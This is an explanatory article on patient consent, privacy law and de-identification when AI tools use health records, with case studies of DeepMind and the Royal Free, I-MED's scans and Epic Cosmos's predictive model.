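# Patient consent, privacy and security when AI tools use health records

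## How health data reaches AI tools and which rules apply

A health record is the collection of notes, test results, scans, prescriptions and bills that a hospital, doctor or insurer keeps about a person. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now routinely work on these records. In health care organisations they summarise clinical notes, suggest billing codes, make predictions about patients and help with messages and payments, according to *AI Governance in Health Information Practice*. Direct care means using a patient's data to treat that patient. Secondary use means any other use, such as research, planning or building a commercial AI model.

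In the United States, the main health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which applies to certain kinds of organisation. In the European Union, it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about people more or less regardless of who holds it. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

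Suppose a nurse at an American hospital takes a woman's blood to check her kidneys. The laboratory result goes into her electronic record with her name, date of birth, record number and the date of the test. It can reach an AI tool by at least four routes: the hospital's own software may read it, the hospital may pass it to an outside contractor, it may go into a research database, or the woman may send it to an app herself. Her legal position depends on which route the result takes.

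HIPAA's Privacy Rule applies to health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and health care providers that handle transactions such as billing electronically. It also applies to their contractors, but not to companies in general. It covers "protected health information", which is health information held by one of these organisations that identifies a person or reasonably could. The rule, published in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, bars these organisations from using or disclosing that information "except as permitted or required".

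### The hospital's own software

A hospital doesn't need a patient's permission to run its own program that checks her kidney result and warns a doctor. The HIPAA Privacy Rule lets it use her information for its own treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking. HHS, the federal health department that issues the rule, explains that many people expect a hospital to use their information to treat them, bill for their care and, to some extent, run its business, and that having to ask each time would interfere with care.

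Treatment and payment mean roughly what they sound like, but operations is a broad category. It includes quality improvement, population-wide work to improve health or cut costs, business planning, audits and the creation of de-identified data. It also includes "training programs", but this refers to training people, not AI models. The main limit for AI is that quality studies count as operations only if producing generalisable knowledge is not their primary purpose. A hospital that uses its own past results to build a kidney-failure predictor for its own wards can therefore plausibly argue that the work is operations. If it does the same work mainly to publish a finding, it is doing research, and different rules apply. Calling a project "quality improvement" doesn't settle the matter. According to *Feeding the Machine* (2026), a guide to these rules by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the answer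 depends on the facts of each use.

A patient may ask the hospital to restrict how it uses her record. The hospital can generally decline, but it must keep to any restriction it accepts. A therapist's private notes of counselling sessions have stronger protection if the therapist keeps them apart from the main record. Most uses of these notes require the patient's signed permission, with exceptions such as the therapist's own use in treating her.

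### An outside contractor

Much of the AI in hospitals comes from outside companies. Under HIPAA, a contractor that handles patient data on a hospital's behalf is a business associate, and the hospital must have a written agreement with it before sharing identifiable records. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* describes how researchers at Stanford signed such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then sent lung patients' clinical notes to the companies' models. The researchers removed names, birth dates and record numbers as a precaution. The notes were still not fully de-identified, but the agreements made it lawful to share them.

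*Navigating promise and perils*, a paper on AI in perinatal mental health care, points out that neither contractor agreements nor research review boards involve the patient. Her protection comes from the terms a contractor agreement must include. The contractor may use the data only as the agreement or the law allows. It must safeguard the data, report breaches, hold its subcontractors to the same terms and, when the contract ends, return or destroy the data "if feasible".

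A contractor generally may not do anything with the record that the hospital itself could not do, except in two cases, which the agreement has to allow. The contractor may use the data for its own "proper management and administration", and it may combine data from several clients to produce analyses for those clients' operations. Whether either exception lets a contractor train its own commercial product is a matter of legal interpretation, because the regulation does not mention AI. Morgan Lewis (2026) advises that organisations cannot rely on identifiable records to train a general-purpose model, even if the records were first used for treatment or operations. *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article in a New York health law journal, is less definite, stating that such training "will not necessarily fall within these categories". It suggests getting signed permission from each patient,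 which it calls hit-or-miss, or using de-identified data.

De-identification gives contractors more freedom to use health records. According to HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information and then use it*, a contractor such as a health information organisation (HIO), which moves records between providers, may strip identifying details from records only if its agreement allows this. Once it has done so properly, it may use the de-identified data for any purpose, subject to other laws. Whether a patient's kidney result is used to build a product can therefore depend on a contract she never sees.

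### Reading a record and training on it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that turn an input into an output. When a finished model reads a patient's result, which engineers call inference, it returns a warning, a summary or a draft note, and its numbers don't change. A copy of the patient's result may remain in the supplier's logs, but that copy is a file that someone can find and delete.

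During training, software runs a record through the model, measures how far the output is from the one it should produce, and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to shrink the gap. After this has been repeated over thousands or millions of records, the woman's result has shifted many of the numbers slightly, and those shifts are mixed with the shifts from everyone else's records. Deleting her record from the hospital's system or the developer's does not change the model. The sure way to remove her contribution is to train the model again without her record, which is expensive for a large model. Whether anyone could extract her details from the model is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

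Rozenblit, Labkoff and Safran (2026), in *From Data Stewardship to Model Stewardship*, argue that training an AI model on patient records is a distinct kind of secondary use. An ordinary study of those records produces findings limited by its methods and sample, whereas a model has "unbounded downstream reach and no expiration date", and a company can sell it to hospitals that had nothing to do with the original data. Their argument is partly about quality of care, since a model also reproduces the practices of the hospital whose records it was trained on. But it bears directly on consent, because a patient who agrees to a study can picture it ending, while a model trained on their records may stay in use indefinitely.

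HIPAA's rules for revoking permission and for returning or destroying data work much better when an AI tool only reads records than when it is trained on them. A patient may revoke a signed permission in writing at any time, except to the extent that the hospital "has taken action in reliance" on it. A finished training run looks very much like such an action, although the rule was not written with models in mind. The contractor's duty to return or destroy data has a similar exception. Where that isn't feasible, the contractor must instead keep protecting the data and limit further use. HIPAA also doesn't give patients a general right to have their data deleted. The rights that a hospital must list for them include seeing, copying and correcting the record, and getting an account of certain disclosures, but not deletion.

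An AI supplier may use a patient's test result to draft a note and keep it to train a model later, and the patient may be unable to tell the two uses apart. *Dissolution of Continuity of Ethical Governance in Data Science Health Research*, a paper on gaps in oversight, warns that commercial contracts may not cover withdrawal or deletion at all. The first remedy it lists is contracts that state which uses they permit and prohibit.

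### A research database

Under HIPAA, research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) said the question of whether building an AI product counts as research is of "paramount importance". If the work is research, a hospital generally needs the patient's authorisation or one of several substitutes. If a company classes the same work as product development, the research safeguards may never apply.

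The first substitute for consent is a waiver, which lets researchers use identifiable records without asking patients. An ethics committee or privacy board can grant one if it finds that the privacy risk is minimal and that both the waiver and the identifiable data are needed to make the research practicable. The researchers must have a plan to protect the identifying details and destroy them as early as they can.

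The second is a "limited data set". The hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier, such as names, phone numbers and record numbers, but may leave in dates, towns and postal codes. The recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone in the data. These data are still protected health information, and the recipient may use them only for research, public health or health care operations.

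The third is de-identification, which takes the data out of HIPAA entirely. There are two ways to meet the standard:

- **Safe Harbor.** The hospital removes 18 listed types of identifier relating to the patient and to her relatives, employers and household. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify her.
- **Expert Determination.** A person with suitable statistical expertise finds that the risk is "very small" that an expected recipient could identify a patient, alone or by combining the data with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results.

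Under Safe Harbor, the hospital would have to remove the woman's name, record number and full date of birth from her kidney result, along with the test date except for the year. It would also have to remove every part of her address below the state, though it could keep the first three digits of her postal code if enough people share them. It could keep the test value, her sex and, if she is under 90, her age. Free text is harder to de-identify. HHS's guidance on the two methods gives the example of a doctor's note recording that the patient is a senior officer of the state university. The hospital must remove that detail even though "occupation" is not on the list.

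The "actual knowledge" condition is fairly easy for a hospital to meet. Having read studies on how researchers re-identify people does not by itself count as actual knowledge. HHS concedes that both de-identification methods leave a risk that is very small but "not zero", and how small it is for scans and long records is disputed. Replacing a name with a code is not enough by itself, because anyone who holds the key can reverse it.

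Once data meet either de-identification standard, HIPAA no longer restricts who receives them, what the recipients build with them or whether they pay. It also does not require anyone to tell the patient. HHS's *FAQ 2085* confirms that a cloud company holding only de-identified records is not a business associate.

### An app the patient connects

The fourth route is the one where the patient chooses, and it is where HIPAA stops. US law gives patients a right to their electronic records and penalises organisations that obstruct it. Hospitals must also offer standard software connections through which an app can fetch the data. As National Law Review's *OCR Issues Five New HIPAA FAQs on Health Information Apps* (2019) summarised the official position, a hospital must generally send the record to the app a patient names, even if it doubts the app's security. (The guidance now stands only so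 far as it fits a 2020 federal court order.)

HIPAA does not protect the copy of a health record held by an app whose maker is neither a HIPAA-bound organisation nor a contractor of one, according to HHS's *Does a HIPAA covered entity bear liability*. The hospital's copy of the kidney result remains under HIPAA.

Other rules still apply. *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*, by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, its rule on reporting health data breaches, and state laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act. A patient's protection therefore depends partly on where she lives and on what the company has promised, because regulators can act against a company that breaks its public promises. The Forum doubts that patients always know this when they move their records.

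### The European rule

In Europe, the GDPR would cover the app's copy as well as the hospital's. It also applies to organisations outside the EU if they target people there or collect data about them (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*).

An organisation needs both a legal basis under Article 6 of the regulation and a further condition under Article 9 to use health data. Article 6 offers six legal bases: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or the organisation's legitimate interests. Article 9 bans the use of certain classes of data, including health data, unless the organisation meets one of ten conditions. These include explicit consent and conditions covering medical diagnosis and care, public health, and scientific research under laws that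 provide safeguards.

A public hospital in Europe that runs the kidney result through its own software will usually rely on its public task and the condition for medical care, and will not ask for consent to use the data. A national research database may rely on public task and the research condition, also without asking for consent. An app will normally need explicit consent. A company that wants the result for its own product often needs either explicit consent or a credible claim to be doing scientific research.

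The legal basis for using a patient's data affects how she can later stop that use. If the basis is consent, she can withdraw it at any time, though this does not make earlier use unlawful. If the basis is a public task or legitimate interests, she can object instead, but the organisation can sometimes override her objection. The GDPR also includes a right to erasure, with exceptions that cover some research. Hashimoto and colleagues list deleting data embedded in a trained model among the problems that may need new law. Data that nobody can reasonably link to a person fall outside the GDPR. The GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers to remove, and coded records remain personal data for anyone with a realistic means of tracing them to a person.

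### Consent to treatment, consent to data use, and notice

People use "consent" to mean several different things, and much of the trouble in this field comes from confusing them.

Consent to treatment is a patient's agreement to what a doctor does to her, after hearing the risks and alternatives. Hashimoto and colleagues think a surgeon who uses AI should explain its part in the operation, including the risks to privacy. A patient who consents to the operation after hearing this has not given the software's maker permission to keep her data for training.

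Consent to the use of data is a separate agreement. Under HIPAA, this is called an authorisation, a signed document in plain language that states which information will go to whom, for what purpose and until when. A hospital needs one to sell identifiable records, for most marketing, and for any use the rule does not otherwise permit. It generally cannot refuse to treat a patient who won't sign, unless the treatment is part of the research. US hospitals may also ask patients to sign a "consent" covering treatment, payment and operations, but this form is optional and, according to HHS, cannot replace an authorisation.

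A hospital must give patients a notice describing how it may use their information, with at least one example each for treatment, payment and operations, and it may not act inconsistently with that notice. The notice does not require the patient's agreement or give her a general right to refuse the uses it describes.

Where organisations do offer a choice, it usually takes one of these forms, and each has its defenders:

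- Opt-in: the organisation uses the data only if the patient agrees.
- Opt-out: the organisation uses the data unless the patient objects.
- Broad consent: the patient agrees once to a range of future uses that nobody has yet specified.
- Dynamic consent: the patient reviews and changes her choices over time, usually through a website or app.

The last two address a problem that AI makes worse. Consent traditionally assumes that someone can describe how the data will be used at the time of collection. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) observes that a person who agrees to diabetes research may not foresee that her record will help to train a commercial product or software for an unrelated condition. Dynamic consent lets her change her mind as new uses appear, but a change of mind about training affects only models that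 have not yet been trained.

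## Google DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital: treatment records used to test an app

In the autumn of 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which then ran three hospitals in the London area, gave identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building a phone app called Streams to warn doctors that a patient's kidneys were failing. The trust did not tell the patients, ask them or give them a chance to refuse. It relied on implied consent, the unspoken permission patients give when they come in for treatment.

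### The agreement, the transfer and the press reports

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. In *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, which became the main critique of the project, the legal academic Powles and the journalist Hodson (2017) link the condition to 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. The warning sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. To spot it, doctors at the Royal Free had to combine results from several computer systems.

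University College London had been working on a faster alert. When that project ended in 2015, the university and the hospital asked DeepMind to build a replacement, and on 29 September the hospital signed an information sharing agreement with Google. According to Williams's High Court judgment in a later lawsuit, *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (2023), the hospital already had a data feed to the university. In October it redirected the feed to DeepMind, because that was easier than setting up a new one, and added a one-off batch of up to four years of older records. But Powles and Hodson date the first transfer to 18 November.

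The feed consisted of electronic messages that the hospital's systems generated for events such as a patient's admission, a test order, a result or a discharge. A message could include the patient's name, date of birth, address and ethnic origin, and sometimes a clinician's free-text note. The hospital also agreed to share coded histories of diagnoses and procedures, including many unrelated to the kidneys, such as the setting of broken bones. The data protection regulator put the number of patients at 1.6 million. Google and DeepMind did not dispute this figure, though neither side in the lawsuit could calculate the exact number.

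Beyond kidney alerts, the agreement let DeepMind use the data to build tools for detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". In October 2015 DeepMind applied for ethical approval to study whether machine learning could predict kidney injury better, and a committee granted it in November. In January 2016 DeepMind and the hospital signed a five-year memorandum in which they anticipated a wide-ranging research partnership. DeepMind says it pursued only the kidney alerts and never used the records for anything else, and nobody produced evidence to the contrary in court.

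DeepMind announced the project on 24 February 2016 without mentioning how many records it held. The magazine *New Scientist* revealed the number on 29 April after an investigation. When the hospital pointed out in May that patients could opt out, DeepMind had already held their records for about half a year. According to Powles and Hodson, neither the hospital nor DeepMind had approached the data protection, medical device or health research authorities before the transfer. The only outside check was a self-assessment form on computer security.

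### What Streams did with the records

Streams used the NHS Decision Tree, a fixed set of rules, rather than machine learning. The rules compare a patient's latest creatinine result with earlier ones. If the change was large enough, the app alerted a kidney specialist or other authorised clinician on an iPhone, where they could also open the patient's record. Nobody trained a model on these records, as researchers later did with the records of 57 million people in England for a model called Foresight. The dispute was entirely about moving, storing and reading identifiable data.

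DeepMind designed the app, Streams, and ran the early tests on invented patients. The last stage of testing, between December 2015 and December 2016, used real records. Hospital clinicians looked for kidney injury in their usual way and compared their findings with the app's. Cían Hughes, a doctor who was central to developing Streams, estimated in evidence that this stage involved 200 to 300 people, all under the kidney team's care. The other records were in the same database, and DeepMind's software had reformatted them for the app, but Hughes said nobody opened them. Doctors began using Streams on the wards in February 2017.

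### Why implied consent did not cover the testing

A doctor in England owes patients a duty of confidence, and sharing a record outside the consultation would ordinarily break it. Implied consent is the exception. People who go to hospital can expect the surgeon, the nurses and the laboratory to see the relevant parts of their record, so the law treats them as having agreed unless they object. An official review in 2013 called this "an unwritten agreement" between the patient and the professionals.

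That agreement covers only direct care, which the official definition ties to the care of "an identified individual". For other uses of identifiable records, a hospital normally needs explicit consent. The main alternative is approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which allows some uses of confidential records without consent. The Royal Free had not asked for consent, and according to the appeal judgment in the lawsuit, *Prismall v Google* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024), it did not use section 251 either. The lawfulness of the transfer therefore depended on whether it was direct care for every patient whose records were included.

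Using the records could plainly count as direct care for a patient whose creatinine was rising. But the Royal Free estimated that kidney injury affected "more than one in six" in-patients. From this, Powles and Hodson inferred that as many as five sixths of the patients might have no care relationship with DeepMind, though they admitted that the true share was very unclear. The records included people who had never had the blood test, had gone home years earlier or had died. The hospital and DeepMind answered that any patient might develop kidney injury later. Powles and Hodson replied that this reasoning would let DeepMind hold the records of everyone in the NHS.

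The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the hospital had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. It found that the hospital had given DeepMind the records to test the app for safety, which was not direct care. The hospital therefore could not rely on implied consent to meet its duty of confidence, and so had breached the Act's first principle, that processing must be fair and lawful. The ICO also found breaches of the principles on excessive data, people's rights and security. According to *Royal Free* (2017), the ICO's press release on the ruling, patients "were not adequately informed".

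The regulator acted against the hospital because the hospital was legally responsible for the data. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Royal Free*, the regulator required the hospital to find a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. It did not fine the hospital. In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), the law firm A&O Shearman doubts that the breach could have met the legal test for a fine, which required the breach to be likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

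In May 2018 the law firm Linklaters, which the hospital had hired for the audit, concluded that testing could count as part of direct care and that the hospital had not breached its duty of confidence. The National Data Guardian, the official who advises the health service on confidentiality, wrote to the regulator in August to disagree.

### The defence and the critics

The hospital and DeepMind had a serious patient safety argument for using the records. In the ethics application, DeepMind said that kidney injury was associated with up to 100,000 hospital deaths a year and that the right care could prevent up to 30% of them. An alert based on changes over time requires past results to be available, and nobody knows in advance which patients will deteriorate. Hughes later estimated that Streams had generated 52,000 alerts, but that number doesn't show how many patients did better because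 of them.

They also argued that the hospital kept control of the data. Under the agreement it remained the "data controller", the body that decides how and why data are used, and DeepMind was a "processor" acting on its instructions. DeepMind encrypted the transfers, kept the records apart from Google's other data and gave only a few staff access to the servers. It promised never to link the records to Google accounts. The agreement also required it to return the data and destroy any that remained when the project ended.

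Powles and Hodson called DeepMind's processing and repurposing of the records "quite possibly unlawful". They complained that the public had no power to find out what the company was doing with the data. Patients had to rely on its assurances, because the agreement allowed far wider uses and did not rule out linking the data or applying AI to them. Powles and Hodson also argued that DeepMind had enough say over how to handle the data to be a joint controller, whatever the agreement called it. They thought the transfer was unnecessary because DeepMind could have waited until a patient had the blood test before fetching their history. If a hospital did need to share everyone's records, they said, it could write to the patients first, as hospitals around Bristol had done in 2015 for a shared record system.

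The complaint that patients had no say seems the strongest part of the critics' case, since it doesn't depend on any suspicion about Google. A letter to patients and a chance to opt out before the transfer would have met that complaint, though they would not have settled whether testing the app was direct care.

According to *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018), the journal editor's account of the dispute, DeepMind formally complained to the journal about Powles and Hodson's paper. DeepMind's clinical lead, Dominic King, sent a letter of response in May 2017. In their published reply, Powles and Hodson called themselves "technology optimists" who wanted hospitals to have advanced digital services without giving up long-held principles. By then, DeepMind had responded to the regulator's ruling with a statement admitting that it had underestimated the rules on patient data and had thought of Streams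 as a tool for clinicians, without making it accountable to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," it wrote.

### Why the patients could not sue together

None of this compensated the patients. Andrew Prismall, who had been treated extensively at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind for breach of data protection law in September 2021 on behalf of all the patients. Later that year the Supreme Court decided *Lloyd v Google*, a case about the tracking of some four million iPhone users. It held that people could get compensation under the 1998 Act only if each of them proved financial loss, injury or distress. Prismall dropped his claim and began another in April 2022 for misuse of private information, a civil wrong for which a court may award damages for loss of control alone.

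He used a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone who has "the same interest" in the claim. Nobody else has to sign up, which is useful when the class is 1.6 million people, most of whom don't know they are in it. Both sides accepted that every member therefore needed a realistic chance of winning, and that the court had to ignore anything that made some patients' claims stronger than others'. So Williams, the High Court judge, had to test the claim on a hypothetical patient with the weakest case the evidence allowed.

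This imaginary patient went to a Royal Free hospital once, about nothing sensitive, and perhaps left before seeing a doctor. The record gave a name and part of an address, with little or nothing about the medical complaint. The patient had already made the visit public, for example on social media. DeepMind stored the record securely for up to a year longer than it needed to, nobody looked at it, and the patient was not upset. Williams held that such a person had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, and could not expect more than nominal damages. In May 2023 she dismissed the whole claim.

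Few real patients can have fitted this description. Linklaters had found an average of more than 100 messages per patient, and someone with long-standing kidney disease would have had a detailed history in the data. Prismall asked for a chance to narrow the class, but Williams refused. She reasoned that how sensitive information is and how public it is are matters of degree, and that nobody could sort people on that basis when most of their names and the contents of their records were unknown.

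She also took a middle position on direct care. Prismall had conceded that using Streams on the wards counted as direct care. Williams thought that loading the records shortly before launch would count too, since the app could not work without them, and that the side-by-side tests on kidney patients were "clearly" direct care. But she found it arguable that sending the data some 16 months before launch, possibly for wider purposes, was not. She differed from the regulator on the tests partly because she accepted Hughes's account that clinicians had opened only a few hundred records. On her reasoning, much of the fault lay in sending the data too early, whereas Powles and Hodson objected to sending most of it at all. Sprintlaw's guide to the case, *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor*, explains that the Court of Appeal did not settle the point.

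The Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024), the court reasoned that patients normally, but not always, have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their medical notes. A patient who has published the same information may not, and one such patient is enough to mean that the class does not share the "same interest". The judges added that class claims of this kind were "always going to be very difficult to bring".

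Sharp and colleagues did not find that the transfer was lawful, and they stressed that individual patients might still have valid claims, subject to time limits. By then more than seven years had passed since the agreed end of the data feed, so those limits were probably an obstacle. Cost is another obstacle, because a person with a modest claim has little reason to sue Google alone, and the organisers of a group claim that people must actively join have to find them first.

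*End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025), by barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, suggested that the ruling had probably ended representative actions over personal data. England has a purpose-built class procedure only for competition and consumer claims, which are heard in the Competition Appeal Tribunal. A claim there that Facebook's owner, Meta, abused its market dominance by making users give up personal data is due for trial in October 2028, according to One Essex Court's *Meta's user damages appeal dismissed by the Court of Appeal* (2026). Patients could use that route only by showing a breach of competition law, which has little to do with whether a hospital kept their confidence. *Prismall v Google*, by the law firm Hausfeld, argues that the government should look again at extending the tribunal's procedure to data protection claims.

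## Training on scans and records with names removed: I-MED in Australia and Epic Cosmos in the United States

The Royal Free gave DeepMind records with the patients' names attached. Other health organisations remove the names first, and in Australia and the United States privacy law then mostly stops applying, so they can usually share the data without asking anyone. I-MED, Australia's largest chain of radiology clinics, did this to build software that reads scans. Hundreds of health systems, most of them American, have pooled their records in Epic Cosmos, and a model trained on them predicts what will happen to a patient.

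### I-MED's scans

I-MED Radiology Network runs 250 clinics and performs more than 6 million procedures a year. In 2019 it partnered with Harrison.ai, a Sydney start-up, and the two set up a joint venture called Annalise.ai. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED gave the venture just under 30 million patient studies (a study is the full set of images from one patient's session) and a similar number of written reports to train its software. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent. Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), published these facts in July 2025 in its *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*.

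Before sharing the data, I-MED separated it from its main database and ran text-recognition software over the records. It replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers with hashes, codes that are hard to turn back into the original. It shifted dates at random within a set number of years and grouped unusual values into broad bands so that patients with rare values would not stand out. It also blacked out writing on the scans, because scanners often print a patient's details on the image.

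The contract barred Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable, and from publishing the data or passing them on for any purpose. Annalise.ai had to store the data in a secure environment and tell I-MED if any personal information arrived by mistake. Such information arrived a very small number of times, and the companies deleted or de-identified it.

Patients learned of the arrangement in September 2024 from the news site Crikey. Early reports such as Information Age's *Patient data used to train Aussie startup's AI* put the number of scans in the hundreds of thousands, far below the total that the regulator later established. Harrison.ai wrote in a leaked email that consent and privacy were "not matters for Harrison to respond to", as Yeni Şafak's *Australia's largest medical imaging provider under probe for data breach* reported. I-MED's privacy policy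 said that it might pass data to research bodies where the law allowed. But only one Australian in five reads and understands such policies, according to the University of Melbourne's *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans*. Some angry patients were reportedly avoiding the company's clinics. Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, voiced concern, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*.

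The regulator began its inquiries the day after the story broke and closed them in 2025 without acting against anyone. Australia's Privacy Act protects information about a person who is identified or "reasonably identifiable". Information is generally not personal if identifying someone from it would take so much work that it almost certainly won't happen, even if it is technically possible. Carly Kind, the privacy commissioner, accepted that some risk of identification remained but found that I-MED had reduced it enough for the data to fall outside the Act. The Act's requirement for consent or a directly related purpose therefore did not apply.

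Kind called the case an example of good privacy practice, but added that the report was not an endorsement of I-MED and that she could still investigate. Her staff had checked sample scans and records that the companies supplied and found no identifying details. That is a reasonable check on whether the removal software worked, but a weaker test than trying to match the records to real people.

### How hospitals pool records in Cosmos

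Epic Systems sells the software that many hospitals use to keep patient records. It has 43.7% of the acute-care hospital market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Its customers can choose to pool their patients' records in a database called Cosmos, which covered more than 320 million people by August 2026. Other suppliers of record software, including Oracle, Veradigm and Athenahealth, run smaller databases of this kind, according to *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI*.

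*Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* (Howat, Martell and colleagues, 2026), an account by Epic staff and Cosmos users, describes how patient records enter Cosmos. The hospital's own system removes direct identifiers before sending the records, which go back to the day the hospital started using Epic. New data follow almost as soon as staff enter them. Epic uses hashed ID codes to link one person's records from several hospitals.

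Epic keeps two copies of the Cosmos data. One is a limited data set, which still has exact dates and postal codes. Users see only totals from this copy, and the software shows any count from 1 to 10 as "10 or fewer". The other copy meets HIPAA's expert-determination standard for de-identified data. Epic has moved each patient's dates forward by a random amount, reduced location to the US state and added random noise to some values. An outside firm reassesses the risk of re-identification every quarter. Trained researchers can examine individual patients' records in this copy, but only inside Epic's secure system, and they cannot take them out of it.

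The hospital agrees to all this in a contract. The *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025) posted by ECU Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, gives Epic and the other members a "perpetual and irrevocable license" to use the data. A hospital can leave, but the data it has already sent stay in the pool so that researchers can recheck their work. Epic has to return or destroy the data only if it closes Cosmos down. The contract bans selling the data, using them for advertising and trying to identify patients. An elected council of 15 people from member organisations oversees the rules, according to Epic's *Cosmos Governance*.

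Under the Cosmos contract, hospitals send data from all patient encounters, though they may leave out what the law or their own policies exclude. The contract does not mention asking patients for permission or letting them object. Each hospital is responsible for deciding whether it may lawfully share the data. If a patient sues over the way Epic or the council has overseen Cosmos, the hospital must cover the claim as far as the law allows, even if Epic was negligent.

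The contract also lets Epic use the data "to improve software and support", which does not obviously fit any of the three purposes HIPAA allows for a limited data set: research, public health and health care operations. Those limits do not apply to de-identified records, which Epic's researchers say they used to train their model.

### The model that Epic trained

Epic built the model with researchers at Microsoft and Yale, first calling it Comet and now Curiosity. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) started with the records of 118 million adults who had visited a doctor or hospital in person at least twice within two years. They trained the model on 90% of these patients' records and kept the rest for testing. The training data included diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, procedures and the time between them, but no doctors' notes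 or images.

The model treats a patient's history as a sequence of events and learns to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. To make a forecast, it generates dozens of possible futures from a patient's record. If 12 out of 60 include a return to hospital within 30 days, the patient's estimated risk is 20%.

Waxler and colleagues compared these forecasts with those of specialised models on 78 tasks, and the general model did as well or better on most. Given one patient who was readmitted to hospital within 30 days and one who was not, it gave the readmitted patient the higher risk 77% of the time, compared with 72% for the best specialised model and 50% for random guessing. It did worse than the specialised models at predicting heart attacks, strokes and heart failure in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the team could not explain why. For acute pancreatitis,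 a sudden inflammation that gives little warning, it was hardly better than chance until the day of diagnosis.

Epic has since trained a larger version on more patients, using 172 million from a dataset of 191 million that includes 49 million people under 18 (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026, *Curiosity-0826-4B*). The new version scored 80% on the readmission test, against 77% for the old one. It can also forecast deaths. Both papers test the model only on past records, and Nagarathnam and colleagues write that "several gaps remain before routine clinical use is feasible", including checks at individual hospitals and in particular groups of patients. Twenty organisations are now validating the model, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027.

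Neither HIPAA nor the Cosmos contract required anyone to ask these patients, or the parents of those who were children, for consent. If a hospital leaves Cosmos, its patients' records still influence the model already trained on them. Epic says that the model contains no identifiable information and that researchers cannot extract patient data from it. Testing these claims requires experiments.

### Is it enough to remove the names?

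A record without a name can still match only one person. In a hypothetical district of 20,000 people whose ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 365 × 80 = 29,200 possible birth dates and, with two sexes, 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. On average, each person shares their combination with 19,999 ÷ 58,400, or about 0.34, other people. If birthdays fall at random, the chance that nobody else shares it is e^(−0.34), or about 71%, so roughly 14,200 of the 20,000 residents are the only person in the district with their birth date and sex.

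Coarser dates and places change this a great deal:

| What the record shows, besides sex | Others who share it, on average | Share of people who are unique |
|---|---|---|
| Full birth date, district of 20,000 | 0.34 | 71% |
| Full birth date, city of 200,000 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Month and year of birth, district of 20,000 | 10.4 | 0.003% |
| Year of birth, district of 20,000 | 125 | practically none |
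| Full birth date, state of 6 million | 103 | practically none |

Dropping the day of the month cuts the number of unique people in the district from about 14,200 to fewer than one. Real populations are less even than this. People in their nineties, for example, stand out more because there are few of them.

A limited data set may include both full birth dates and postal codes, so its risk in a small area is close to that in the first row. That is a good reason for Epic to show users only totals from that data set. Safe Harbor, HIPAA's list of identifiers to remove, lets records keep the year of birth and a postal area of more than 20,000 people, so the risk is at worst about that in the fourth row.

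But a health record contains much more than a birth date. If the only personal details it shows are sex, month and year of birth, and a state of 6 million people, about 3,100 other people will match. If each of them went into hospital once in the past ten years, their admissions are spread over 3,650 days, so on average fewer than one of them shares a given patient's admission date. To someone who knows that exact date, about 42% of patients are unique again. Longer histories make patients easier to identify, and 39% of the patients in Cosmos have at least five years of records.

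I-MED and Epic both shifted the dates, which blocks that search. But Epic shifts all of one patient's dates by the same amount, because researchers need to know how long things took. This preserves the gaps between events, so someone who knew how far apart a woman had her three children could look for that pattern.

To re-identify someone, an attacker needs a record that is unique and a named source to match it to. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched hospital data on Massachusetts state employees, with names removed, to a public voter list and identified the records of the governor, William Weld. She later estimated, in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), that postal code, sex and full birth date were likely to single out 87% of Americans.

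In 2016, a few years before I-MED began sharing scans, Australia's federal health department published medical billing records for about 2.9 million people with the names removed. In *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague reported finding unique records that matched public facts about seven prominent Australians, including members of parliament and a footballer.

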